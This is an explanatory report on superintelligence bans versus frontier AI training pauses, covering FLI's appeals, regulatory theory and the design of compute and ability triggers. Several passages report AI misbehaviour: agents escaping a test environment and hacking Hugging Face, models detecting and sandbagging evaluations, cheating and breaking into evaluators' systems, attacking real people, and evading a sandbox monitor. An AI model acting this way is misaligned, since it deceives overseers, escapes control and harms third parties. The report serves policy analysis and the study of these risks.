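# Banning superintelligence or pausing frontier AI training: how the two restrictions differ and how to judge them

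## What the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement ask for

Proposals to restrict the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) come in two main forms. A superintelligence ban forbids the creation of AI that far exceeds human ability and leaves other AI alone. A training pause temporarily stops developers from training models above a stated size or strength, whether or not those models would be superintelligent. Journalists and lawmakers often treat the two as one demand, partly because the same organisation launched the best-known appeal for each. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, published an open letter of about a page calling for a pause in March 2023, and a statement with a one-sentence demand for a ban in October 2025.

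### The terms

Developers train a modern AI model by running it on enormous amounts of text, code or other data and adjusting its internal numbers step by step to improve its output. They usually then train it further, for a particular task or to make it more useful in general, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls fine-tuning. Restricting training is attractive because it happens before anyone can use the model, but at that stage no one knows quite what the model will be able to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, limits computing power only as a second-best option, because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" a new system's abilities.

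Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that sixteen H100s, a type of chip common in AI data centres, take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would take the same sixteen chips almost six years. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a run a hundred times larger, 3×10²⁶ FLOP, as its example for 2026. Such a run takes about 83 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what Estonia uses in four days.

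A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. The term has no fixed lower limit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no threshold for size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology changes. A law that used the term without specifying a date or a numerical threshold would cover different models every year.

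Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and AI researcher who co-founded and leads FLI, describes it as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human. He said in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that AGI by this standard did not exist in July 2026; a paper he co-wrote had put GPT-4 at 27% of the way there and GPT-5 at 57%. Two months later, Axios reported that OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly talking about AGI's arrival.

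Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is a much higher bar than AGI. A model that beat every living mathematician at mathematics would still fall short if ordinary people could do many other kinds of mental work better. Even so, superintelligence may come soon after AGI, because AI that matched human researchers could take over the work of building its successors. In its full form, this process is called recursive self-improvement. Tegmark gave Democracy Now! the example of someone who presses a button on ChatGPT-7 and comes back later to find that it has created ChatGPT-8.

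In September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). A US federal ban on "superintelligence" that didn't define the term could therefore look like a ban on all AI.

### The letter of March 2023

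The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest language model at the time, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

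The 2023 letter asked labs to use the six months to write shared safety protocols with independent experts. The protocols were to be subject to outside audit and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked policymakers to speed up work on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, a system of audits and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledged that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and said that a pause could help build the political will for it. Neither text specifies what should happen if the six months ended before the protocols were written.

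According to the FAQ, the letter's demand applied to "a very small pool of actors", the few companies able to train something beyond GPT-4. It did not call for a halt to all AI research and development or for the withdrawal of products already on the market. The letter itself says "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general" and asks researchers to refocus on making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. The FAQ notes that it gives the institute's view, which the people who signed the letter did not necessarily share.

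One question in the FAQ is how a pause could work when nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. The institute answered that most researchers took the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it didn't specify one. Elsewhere, the FAQ describes a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is a slightly different rule. A developer who got more ability out of less computing power would break the letter's version but comply with the FAQ's. Tegmark expected such efficiency gains. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), an interview for the news site Semafor, he cited the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, as proof that something as capable as GPT-4 could need vastly less hardware.

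The Future of Life Institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had stopped experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) because of possible hazards, and the conference then prohibited some experiments and set rules for the rest. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because the biologists had stopped voluntarily and the AI companies of 2023 were commercial rivals.

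### Why no pause followed

The companies kept training. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom" with one another, so that "no company can pause alone". The FAQ had predicted this pressure and proposed countering it with a public commitment by all the labs at once. The labs made no such commitment, and governments did not impose the moratorium that the letter had called for as a fallback.

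Tegmark also told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal was to let people discuss a slowdown without being taken for Luddites, and by that measure he called the letter an overwhelming success. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the British government's AI safety summit planned for that November. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) also listed a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law and emergency meetings at the White House. Tegmark had organised the letter, so he had reason to judge it favourably, and ChatGPT's sudden fame might have led to some of these events without it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, was more critical in the same publication: "No new laws have passed", he said, and no major company had committed to openness about its training data.

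Tegmark had meanwhile replaced the six-month limit in his demand with a condition. He told The Guardian that work on models more powerful than the existing ones had to stop "until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards". The 2025 statement also sets a condition rather than a fixed period.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still making the argument about racing in September 2026, when he said "We can't pause" because China would not, as Axios reported. There has been one partial exception to Tegmark's rule. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The accident led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier-model development by itself.

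### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The demand does not specify a model, company, amount of computing power or date.

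The 2025 statement doesn't define superintelligence either. The words "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" appear in a paragraph of context above the demand and describe what leading AI companies have said they want to build. Other versions from the same campaign are looser. The institute's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. (The online copy is dated March 2026.) Under that wording, a system could be worse than people at a large minority of tasks and still be banned.

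A 2026 declaration, reproduced on the Stop the Race to Replace Humans campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the 2025 statement's prohibition almost word for word but changes the condition for lifting it. The declaration asks for consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely", where the 2025 statement has "will be done". Scientists could agree that a safe method exists long before they agreed that the companies would use it, so the new wording makes the ban much easier to lift.

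| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger (the fact that brings the restriction into force) | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | No fixed term |
| Exit | No test for resuming; labs write safety protocols in the meantime | Not before broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
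| Addressee | All AI labs; governments if the labs fail to act | Nobody named |
| What stays permitted | Other AI research, improvement of existing systems, products already on the market | No list; the context paragraph speaks well of "innovative AI tools" |

In practice, the letter and the statement differ on models that are stronger than GPT-4 but weaker than superintelligence. The letter would have stopped the training of these models, which the statement allows. Every frontier model released since 2023 is in this range, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

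The 2025 statement does not name an addressee, so it can be read in different ways. It seems to be addressed to governments, since only they can prohibit something by law. Yet the Fortune headline for Nolan (2025), *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, described the signatories as calling on AI labs to halt their pursuit of superintelligence. Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that many people had asked him why the statement did not define its terms as a law would. He answered that detailed wording should come after the political will for a ban. He compared this with laws against child pornography, where experts and legislators worked out who counts as a child only after there was broad agreement that some ban was necessary.

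### How the signatories tell the ban from a pause

Press coverage confused the two demands from the first day. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) used "pause" in its headline and reported that 64% of US adults polled wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development. In the launch release, Hardin instead gave 64% as the share who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. A person could easily hold that view and still oppose an immediate pause on advanced AI development.

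Some signatories have tried to distinguish the 2025 statement from the 2023 letter. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Sydney who signed in 2025, wrote in an essay republished by Asia Times that the statement "is not a call for a temporary pause, as we saw in 2023", and called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed both texts, seems to contradict her. In the release by Hardin, he said the 2025 proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The text gives some support to both readings, since it calls for a "prohibition" but attaches conditions to it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* contrasts the 2023 letter, which it describes as a specific policy with a clear time frame, with the 2025 statement, which it describes as a declaration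 of shared opinion that also calls for action.

Tegmark separates the two restrictions by the kind of AI at stake. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and complained that many people he had met on Capitol Hill saw only a choice to "go forward or stop". Tegmark wants companies to aggressively pursue controllable tools, such as self-driving cars or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but he would gladly wait twenty years for superintelligence. In 2023 he had instead targeted "ever more gigantic models", as he put it to Albergotti, without distinguishing tools from other AI.

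Ball doubted that the two paths would stay separate in a statute. He found the idea of superintelligence vague and expected any legal definition to cover AI that people would want. His example was a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and was better than any person at coding and legal reasoning, but was not especially dangerous. That example has become less hypothetical since Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Ball thought lawmakers would in practice allow the next generation of GPT and forbid the one after it. Such a ban would work much like the pause requested in the 2023 letter, with a newer model in place of GPT-4. Tegmark replied that a law could list the harms society will not accept and leave companies to show that their systems will not cause them, instead of defining superintelligence.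 Ball answered that this would be a licensing regime, not a ban on superintelligence.

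## Choosing the trigger: the result, a warning sign or an input

Ball and Tegmark's disagreement was really about what should trigger the law. There are three main options. The trigger can be the result, so that the law applies when a developer builds superintelligence. It can be a warning sign, usually an ability people expect to appear shortly before superintelligence, such as doing AI research with little human help. Or it can be an input, which for AI nearly always means the computing power used in training. The 2025 statement relies on the result, while the FAQ on the 2023 letter suggested an input. Regulators of food, factories and buildings have faced the same choice for decades, and some of their mistakes are relevant to AI.

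### What regulatory theory recommends

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Technology-based regulation specifies which equipment or methods firms must use. Performance-based regulation sets a result that firms must reach or avoid and lets them choose how, so a superintelligence ban is of this type. Management-based regulation requires firms to study their own hazards and plan how to control them. For example, in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to find the points in their own process where contamination could occur, set limits there and keep records. Inspectors had previously checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal microbes.

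Coglianese and Lazer say that the best type of rule depends on two things. If the government can measure the result cheaply, performance-based rules are usually better, because firms will look for the least costly way to comply. If firms work in similar ways and their technology changes slowly, the government can find a good method and require everyone to use it. The case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds, because firms know far more about their risks than the regulator does.

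Frontier AI seems to fit that last description. No regulator can easily measure how dangerous a model is before people use it. The few leading developers work in similar ways, but Coglianese and Lazer count a sector as homogeneous only if its technology is also fairly stable, and these developers' methods change from year to year. Some developers already do something like management-based regulation voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, sets out the company's case, claim by claim, that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and lists the case's limitations. The report also records that Anthropic has updated its own threshold for the automation of AI research. This shows the weakness of the approach as a ban, because the company that has to stay below the threshold also sets it.

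A law could require such plans and have a regulator approve them, but the record in environmental regulation is not encouraging. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to follow the plans. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that the results of such strategies were "unlikely to be significant or reliable enough" for environmental protection to depend on them alone. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would presumably want a more reliable safeguard than environmental protection requires.

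A compute cap, meaning a legal limit on the computing power used for one training run or at one site, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three types. It limits what firms do while they work, as a technology rule would, but its supporters mostly defend it as a stand-in for the result. Coglianese and Lazer say in a footnote that a regulator who can accurately project a result from inputs has, in effect, measured the result. Their example is carbon dioxide, which a regulator can calculate from the fuel burned without putting a detector on the chimney. Compute is a less stable proxy than coal, because the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year, while the carbon dioxide released by a tonne of a given coal stays about the same.

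Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, drew a different distinction in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule specifies what the law requires before people act, like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", leaves a court to decide this afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to obey and apply, because every driver and judge has to work out what "excessive" means. In Kaplow's analysis, rules therefore suit conduct that happens often and in much the same way, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

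Building superintelligence would be extremely rare, so by Kaplow's reasoning a standard, such as Tegmark's list of unacceptable harms, looks attractive. But a court that applied the standard after the harm occurred would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. A licensing authority could apply it before training starts, but would then have to predict what the training will produce.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared regulating firms in advance with making them liable for harm afterwards. Liability works better when firms understand their risks better than the regulator does, and it's cheaper to run because courts get involved only after someone suffers harm. Regulation works better when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims might never sue. Shavell thought most risks call for a mixture of the two.

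Frontier AI developers know more about the risks than regulators do, which favours liability. Liability may be enough for ordinary harms, such as bad advice from a medical chatbot. But no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that supporters of a ban fear, and there might be nobody left to sue. So if those supporters are even roughly right about the danger, Shavell's analysis supports control in advance, and the trigger has to be something a regulator can observe before the harm occurs.

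### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand used a result as the trigger for every new building in the country. On 1 January 1993, a code that described how a finished building had to perform took the place of detailed building standards. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the aim was to help the economy by allowing more innovation and efficiency in construction. The code essentially required outer walls to keep out any water that could cause dampness or damage.

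The government also published "acceptable solutions", ready-made designs that counted as compliant, but they covered little. The one for exterior cladding gave only nominal coverage to three types of wall and did not effectively cover windows, according to the trade magazine Building Today. Architects were supposed to design everything else from the code's general statements.

Many builders then used unfamiliar materials, some of which kept water out only if builders strictly followed the manufacturer's instructions. NZ Herald also blames poor design and a lack of oversight by local councils, and Mosley, a former local government manager, points to political pressure to make building cheaper. Water got in unseen behind the cladding and rotted the timber frames.

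*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers' estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the financial liability from leaky homes, which was the lowest estimate in circulation. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives a range up to NZ$33 billion, or 18% of New Zealand's annual output. The top figure assumes 110,000 homes at NZ$300,000 each. In 2019 the author Peter Dyer estimated a total of at least 174,000 homes and NZ$47 billion.

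Building Today defends the code on the ground that "not one leaky building complied" with it. This is probably a correct reading of the code, and it's the most important part of the story for anyone drafting a superintelligence ban. A rule against leaking walls correctly identifies every leaking wall as illegal, but only once the wall leaks, so New Zealand's trigger protected very few people even though it was almost never wrong.

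It was also unclear who was responsible for the failure. In 1995 the national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, found North Shore City Council's inspection methods satisfactory. In 2003 it reviewed much the same methods and was highly critical. The council sued the regulator, but a divided Supreme Court found in effect that the regulator bore little or no legal liability, as *The BIA and leaky buildings* recounts. Councils were more exposed to claims, because New Zealand's courts, unlike Britain's, accept that a council can owe money to the owner of a defective home it approved. Palmer's *Local Authority Liability in New Zealand for Defective Homes* traces this difference to a 1996 Privy Council decision.

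The political scientist Peter May, whose 2003 article called the episode "the saga of leaky buildings", thought the main gap was in accountability. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, found similar gaps in the regulation of fire safety, food and nuclear power plants, and warned that such gaps can let industry gain a subtle hold over its regulator. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that local authorities ran the system separately, with weak feedback between them. It also finds that insurance and lawsuits failed to identify and price the main causes of the leaks. This is a reason against relying on liability when a technology is new.

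Several of these causes apply to AI. The 2025 statement's demand is at least as general as the requirement that walls keep water out, and no acceptable solutions accompany it. Developers try new training methods before they know the weaknesses, as the builders did with new cladding. Competition gives them a reason to save time on checks. A dangerous ability can also go unnoticed in a finished model, like water behind a wall.

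The scattered councils are less of a worry here, because only a few companies train frontier models and a single regulator could compare all of them and pass on what it learned. Drafters can settle in the statute whether that regulator must answer for its mistakes, which New Zealand did not do.

*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes how New Zealand replaced the old regime in 2004 with one that was still performance-based but more conservative. Mumford, in *Best Practice Regulation*, sees this as part of a common pattern in which regulators adopt an approach with optimism, are disappointed by it, and adopt another. That is tolerable for houses, which owners can repair at great expense, but it's no use for a harm that happens once and can't be undone.

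### How the Chemical Weapons Convention combines triggers

A law can use more than one trigger. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that nearly every state has joined, defines the weapons it bans by purpose. It counts any toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making it, as a weapon unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and kept in types and amounts that match that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for cleaning drinking water but is a chemical weapon when used in a bomb.

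Inspectors can't see what a chemical is intended for, so the treaty adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The other two schedules cover chemicals that industry uses. Plants that handle more than a set amount of these must declare it and, in many cases, admit inspectors. The treaty states that the lists do not define chemical weapons.

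This became important in 2018, when attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Novichoks were not on any of the lists, but the general ban still made them illegal because poisoning someone isn't a permitted purpose. The member states added them to Schedule 1 the following year. The lists are more useful in ordinary years, when they give inspectors something to count.

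*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) names the convention as one of the models for a draft treaty on AI. One clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever method produces them. Another bans any system whose training uses more than a stated amount of computing power. The draft describes its compute thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and requires states to review them at least once a year.

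AI differs from chemistry in important ways, though. A chemist who identifies sarin in a sample already knows what it does, but nobody can examine a planned training run and say what the model will be able to do. Large training runs also have many peaceful uses, while sarin has hardly any, so a list for AI will catch far more harmless activity. Most of the convention's lists only lead to declarations and inspections, whereas Miotti's upper threshold is a prohibition.

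Purpose would make a poor trigger for AI as well. A law against trying to build superintelligence would be easy to apply at first, because several leading companies say they want to build it, but a company could stop saying so and carry on with the same work. It could also create superintelligence without meaning to, which is hard to imagine with a nerve agent.

### Four tests for a trigger

A drafter can compare triggers by asking whether an inspector could observe each one before any harm occurs, how often it would catch harmless systems, how often it would miss dangerous ones, and how easily a developer could game it.

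| | Result: superintelligence | Warning sign: a chosen ability | Input: computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable before harm? | Barely, if at all | Yes, if the tests work, but only once part of the training is done | Yes, before training starts |
| Catches harmless systems? | Rarely, if the definition is strict | Sometimes, depending on the ability | Often |
| Misses dangerous systems? | Rarely on paper; in practice, whenever nobody can prove what a system can do | When tests understate ability or the danger comes from another ability | When better methods need less computing power |
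| How to game it | Dispute the definition; leave the system bad at something | Train for a low score; choose easy tests | Hide chips; split up runs; move work out of training |

A strict definition of superintelligence would rarely catch anything harmless, but it's easy to get around. A developer could leave the system bad at a few kinds of work, or build several specialised models that together do everything and argue that no single one qualifies. Looser wording closes these gaps but creates the problem Ball described, where the ban covers AI people want. Miotti's draft, for example, counts a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human level in "most or all domains".

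*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, makes one of the fullest cases for using computing power as the trigger. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before the run starts, and an outsider can check the figure. When the paper was published, models trained with more computing power were generally more capable. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. But Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to serve as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and advised against using it alone to decide what a developer must do.

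US chemical safety law has used an input as a filter since 1992. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, a firm that keeps more than a specified amount of a listed chemical has to analyse what could go wrong and write procedures to prevent it. The amount only determines which firms have to do this work. If a filter catches a harmless AI system, the developer loses some time on paperwork, but a ban would keep that system from everyone. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore doesn't justify a compute cap on its own. The case for a cap also depends on the claim that missing a dangerous system would be much worse than stopping many harmless ones.

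Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, was much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computing power and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Newer, smaller models kept beating older, larger ones. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, from 2023.

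A standard estimate of training FLOP is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. This gives about 7×10²³ FLOP for the Llama model, with 8 billion values and 15 trillion tokens, and about 3.8×10²⁴ for Falcon, with 180 billion values and 3.5 trillion tokens. Llama, the better model, used roughly a fifth of the computing power, so a threshold between the two would have stopped Falcon and allowed Llama.

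Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a model after training, for instance by giving it tools or more time to work on each answer, and that most of these improvements fall outside a limit on training. She recommended thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines computing power with other signs of risk.

Since then, supporters of a cap have accepted much of this criticism but still want one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and that a training run at its limit will probably produce a better model by the time the agreement starts than it would today. It keeps the limit because inspectors can find the chips, which are expensive, specialised and needed in the thousands. It also restricts research into better algorithms,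 to slow the improvement in methods. That helps with the cases the cap misses, but an idea for an algorithm is far harder to detect than a data centre.

Even a numerical limit needs careful drafting. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which store each number in 32 binary digits. Developers now do most of their training in 16 or 8 bits because it's faster. Taken literally, the treaty's definition would exclude most of the arithmetic in a modern training run.

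A warning sign is closer to the danger than computing power is, and it appears earlier than superintelligence. Drafters have to choose which abilities count as warning signs. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a 2026 US bill, lists precursor traits for this purpose. The obvious candidate is AI R&D automation, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. But AI already does part of this research, so drafters would have to specify how much automation triggers the restriction and who measures it.

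### Ability tests when the model notices the test

Measuring abilities has become harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models before their release, studies this as part of the wider problem of monitoring AI systems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers often use one AI system to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

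In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, also covers this result. The model's abilities may still be measurable, because an alignment evaluation examines what a model chooses to do, while an ability test measures what it can do when it tries. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual and still solve every mathematics problem as well as it can.

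A model can also consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a separate Anthropic figure. In 43% of its automated behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to an actual choice. Cheema complains that Anthropic does little to estimate how the choices changed, or by how much.

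There is some direct evidence of an effect on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The test used only one task and one added line, which peralice had picked as the most telling of the changes in an earlier post, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

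Interpreting the 96% also requires knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it suspected one 96% of the time there too, it would have no reason to behave differently in the two settings, and the test results would carry over. The model's suspicion is sometimes wrong. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is fake.

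To underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, a model must recognise that it is being tested, and the 96% does show that this condition is largely met. The model would also need a reason to score low and the skill to do so convincingly. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI findings that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, with no evidence as of January 2026 that they do it spontaneously. Sandbagging is also difficult to detect. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a contest that evaluated ten detection methods, in which auditors could not reliably identify the models that an opposing team had trained to underperform.

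Reading a model's written reasoning may help less than it used to. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes without writing down any steps. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could probably also give a wrong answer on purpose without its written reasoning showing it.

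An ability trigger would give developers an incentive to get low scores, since a high score would make a model illegal. They would have this incentive whether or not the model had any aims of its own. Volkswagen had a similar incentive to cheat on emissions tests. In 2015 US regulators found that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a test and cut emissions until the test was over. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

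Scores can also be too high. AISI has caught models cheating in its evaluations, and says its counts are lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. In one cyber test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. If it had succeeded, a careless reader of the results might have credited it with solving the original task.

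Even an honest score depends on what the evaluator counts. AISI had Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, try to break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The model refused in 64% of runs. AISI excluded these and found that 45% of the remaining attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusals were counted as failures, the rate would be about 16%. The higher figure is the better measure of ability, but a developer would have reason to report the lower one if the law didn't specify which to use.

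If someone has ruled out cheating, passing a test is still good evidence that the model has the ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A statute could therefore use ability tests to show that a system has crossed the line, but it should not treat a low score as proof that a system is below it, especially when the developer ran the test.

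## Racing up to the line when only superintelligence is banned

Even with a perfect test for superintelligence, a ban on superintelligence alone would allow every step towards it, and most of those steps make money. Critics of such a ban expect developers to race up to the line and stay so close to it that one of them crosses, by accident or on purpose, before anyone can react.

### Why developers would crowd the line

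A model that can do more of a programmer's or a lawyer's work sells for more, up to the point where the ban applies. The most capable model the ban allows might become more valuable under it, since customers would know that nothing better was coming. A model that can do AI research is also worth a lot to its developer, because it speeds up work on every other product.

A company that stopped well short of the line would lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that carried on. Something like this may already be happening. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that outside researchers inside Anthropic at the time found it was improving its models about twice as fast as a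 year earlier.

The line's vagueness adds to the pressure. A cautious developer that isn't sure whether its next model would count as superintelligence stops early and gives up the sales. A bolder one trains the model and argues that it isn't superintelligence because it still does a few kinds of work badly. Unless the regulator can prove otherwise, the bolder company keeps the profits, and the cautious one has a reason to be less careful next time.

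A developer just below the line also has nearly everything it needs to cross: the chips, the staff, the methods, and AI systems good enough to do much of the remaining research. Its rivals know this, so each has a reason to be ready to cross quickly in case another does. Rival states would have the same worry about each other.

Racing up to the line doesn't make a ban worse than having no law, because AI companies race anyway and without a ban they have no legal reason to stop short of superintelligence. Other legal thresholds also lead companies to cluster just below them. Many French labour rules begin to apply at 50 employees, and France has far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. But a French firm that miscounts its employees only breaks a labour rule, while a developer that misjudges where superintelligence begins may do something nobody can undo. The safety of a ban therefore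 depends on how much room it leaves between the level of capability where developers cluster and the level where the danger starts.

### An example of crossing by mistake

Suppose, for illustration, that ability is a single number, that the law draws a line at some value of it, and that each developer stops once its best model scores one standard error below the line. (The standard error is the typical size of the gap between a measured score and the true one.) If the errors follow a bell curve and aren't biased in either direction, the chance that a given developer's model has a true ability above the line is about 16%. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one has crossed is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. If they all stop two standard errors below the line, these chances fall to about 2% and 11%.

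The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since developers use many of the same benchmarks. If all five developers made exactly the same error, the chance that any had crossed the line would be only 16%, but if one had crossed it, all five would have.

Bias in the tests is a bigger problem. Suppose they understated ability by one standard error, perhaps because models detected them and underperformed. If a developer believed it was one standard error below the line, its corrected estimate would be at the line, and it would have a 50% chance of having crossed. With five such developers, the chance that at least one had crossed would be 97%.

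The standard error may also be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models and has studied for years how well they do AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they report that the abilities involved are also getting harder to measure. If the standard error does grow, a developer that wanted to stay two standard errors below the line would have to give up more and more ability, and its rivals might not.

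### An example of warning time

A second illustrative example shows how long a government would have to act:

warning time = distance ÷ speed − lag

The distance is how many years of progress, at the old pace, separate the best model from superintelligence. The speed is today's pace as a multiple of the old one. The lag is the time it takes to notice the danger, measure it, persuade the regulator and possibly win in court before the rule takes effect. The table assumes a distance of 2 years and a lag of 0.75 years (nine months). Both values are illustrative, not estimates.

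| Speed of progress | Time until superintelligence | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 2 years | 1.25 years |
| 1.3 times | 1.54 years | 0.79 years |
| 2 times | 1 year | 0.25 years |
| 3 times | 0.67 years | −0.08 years |

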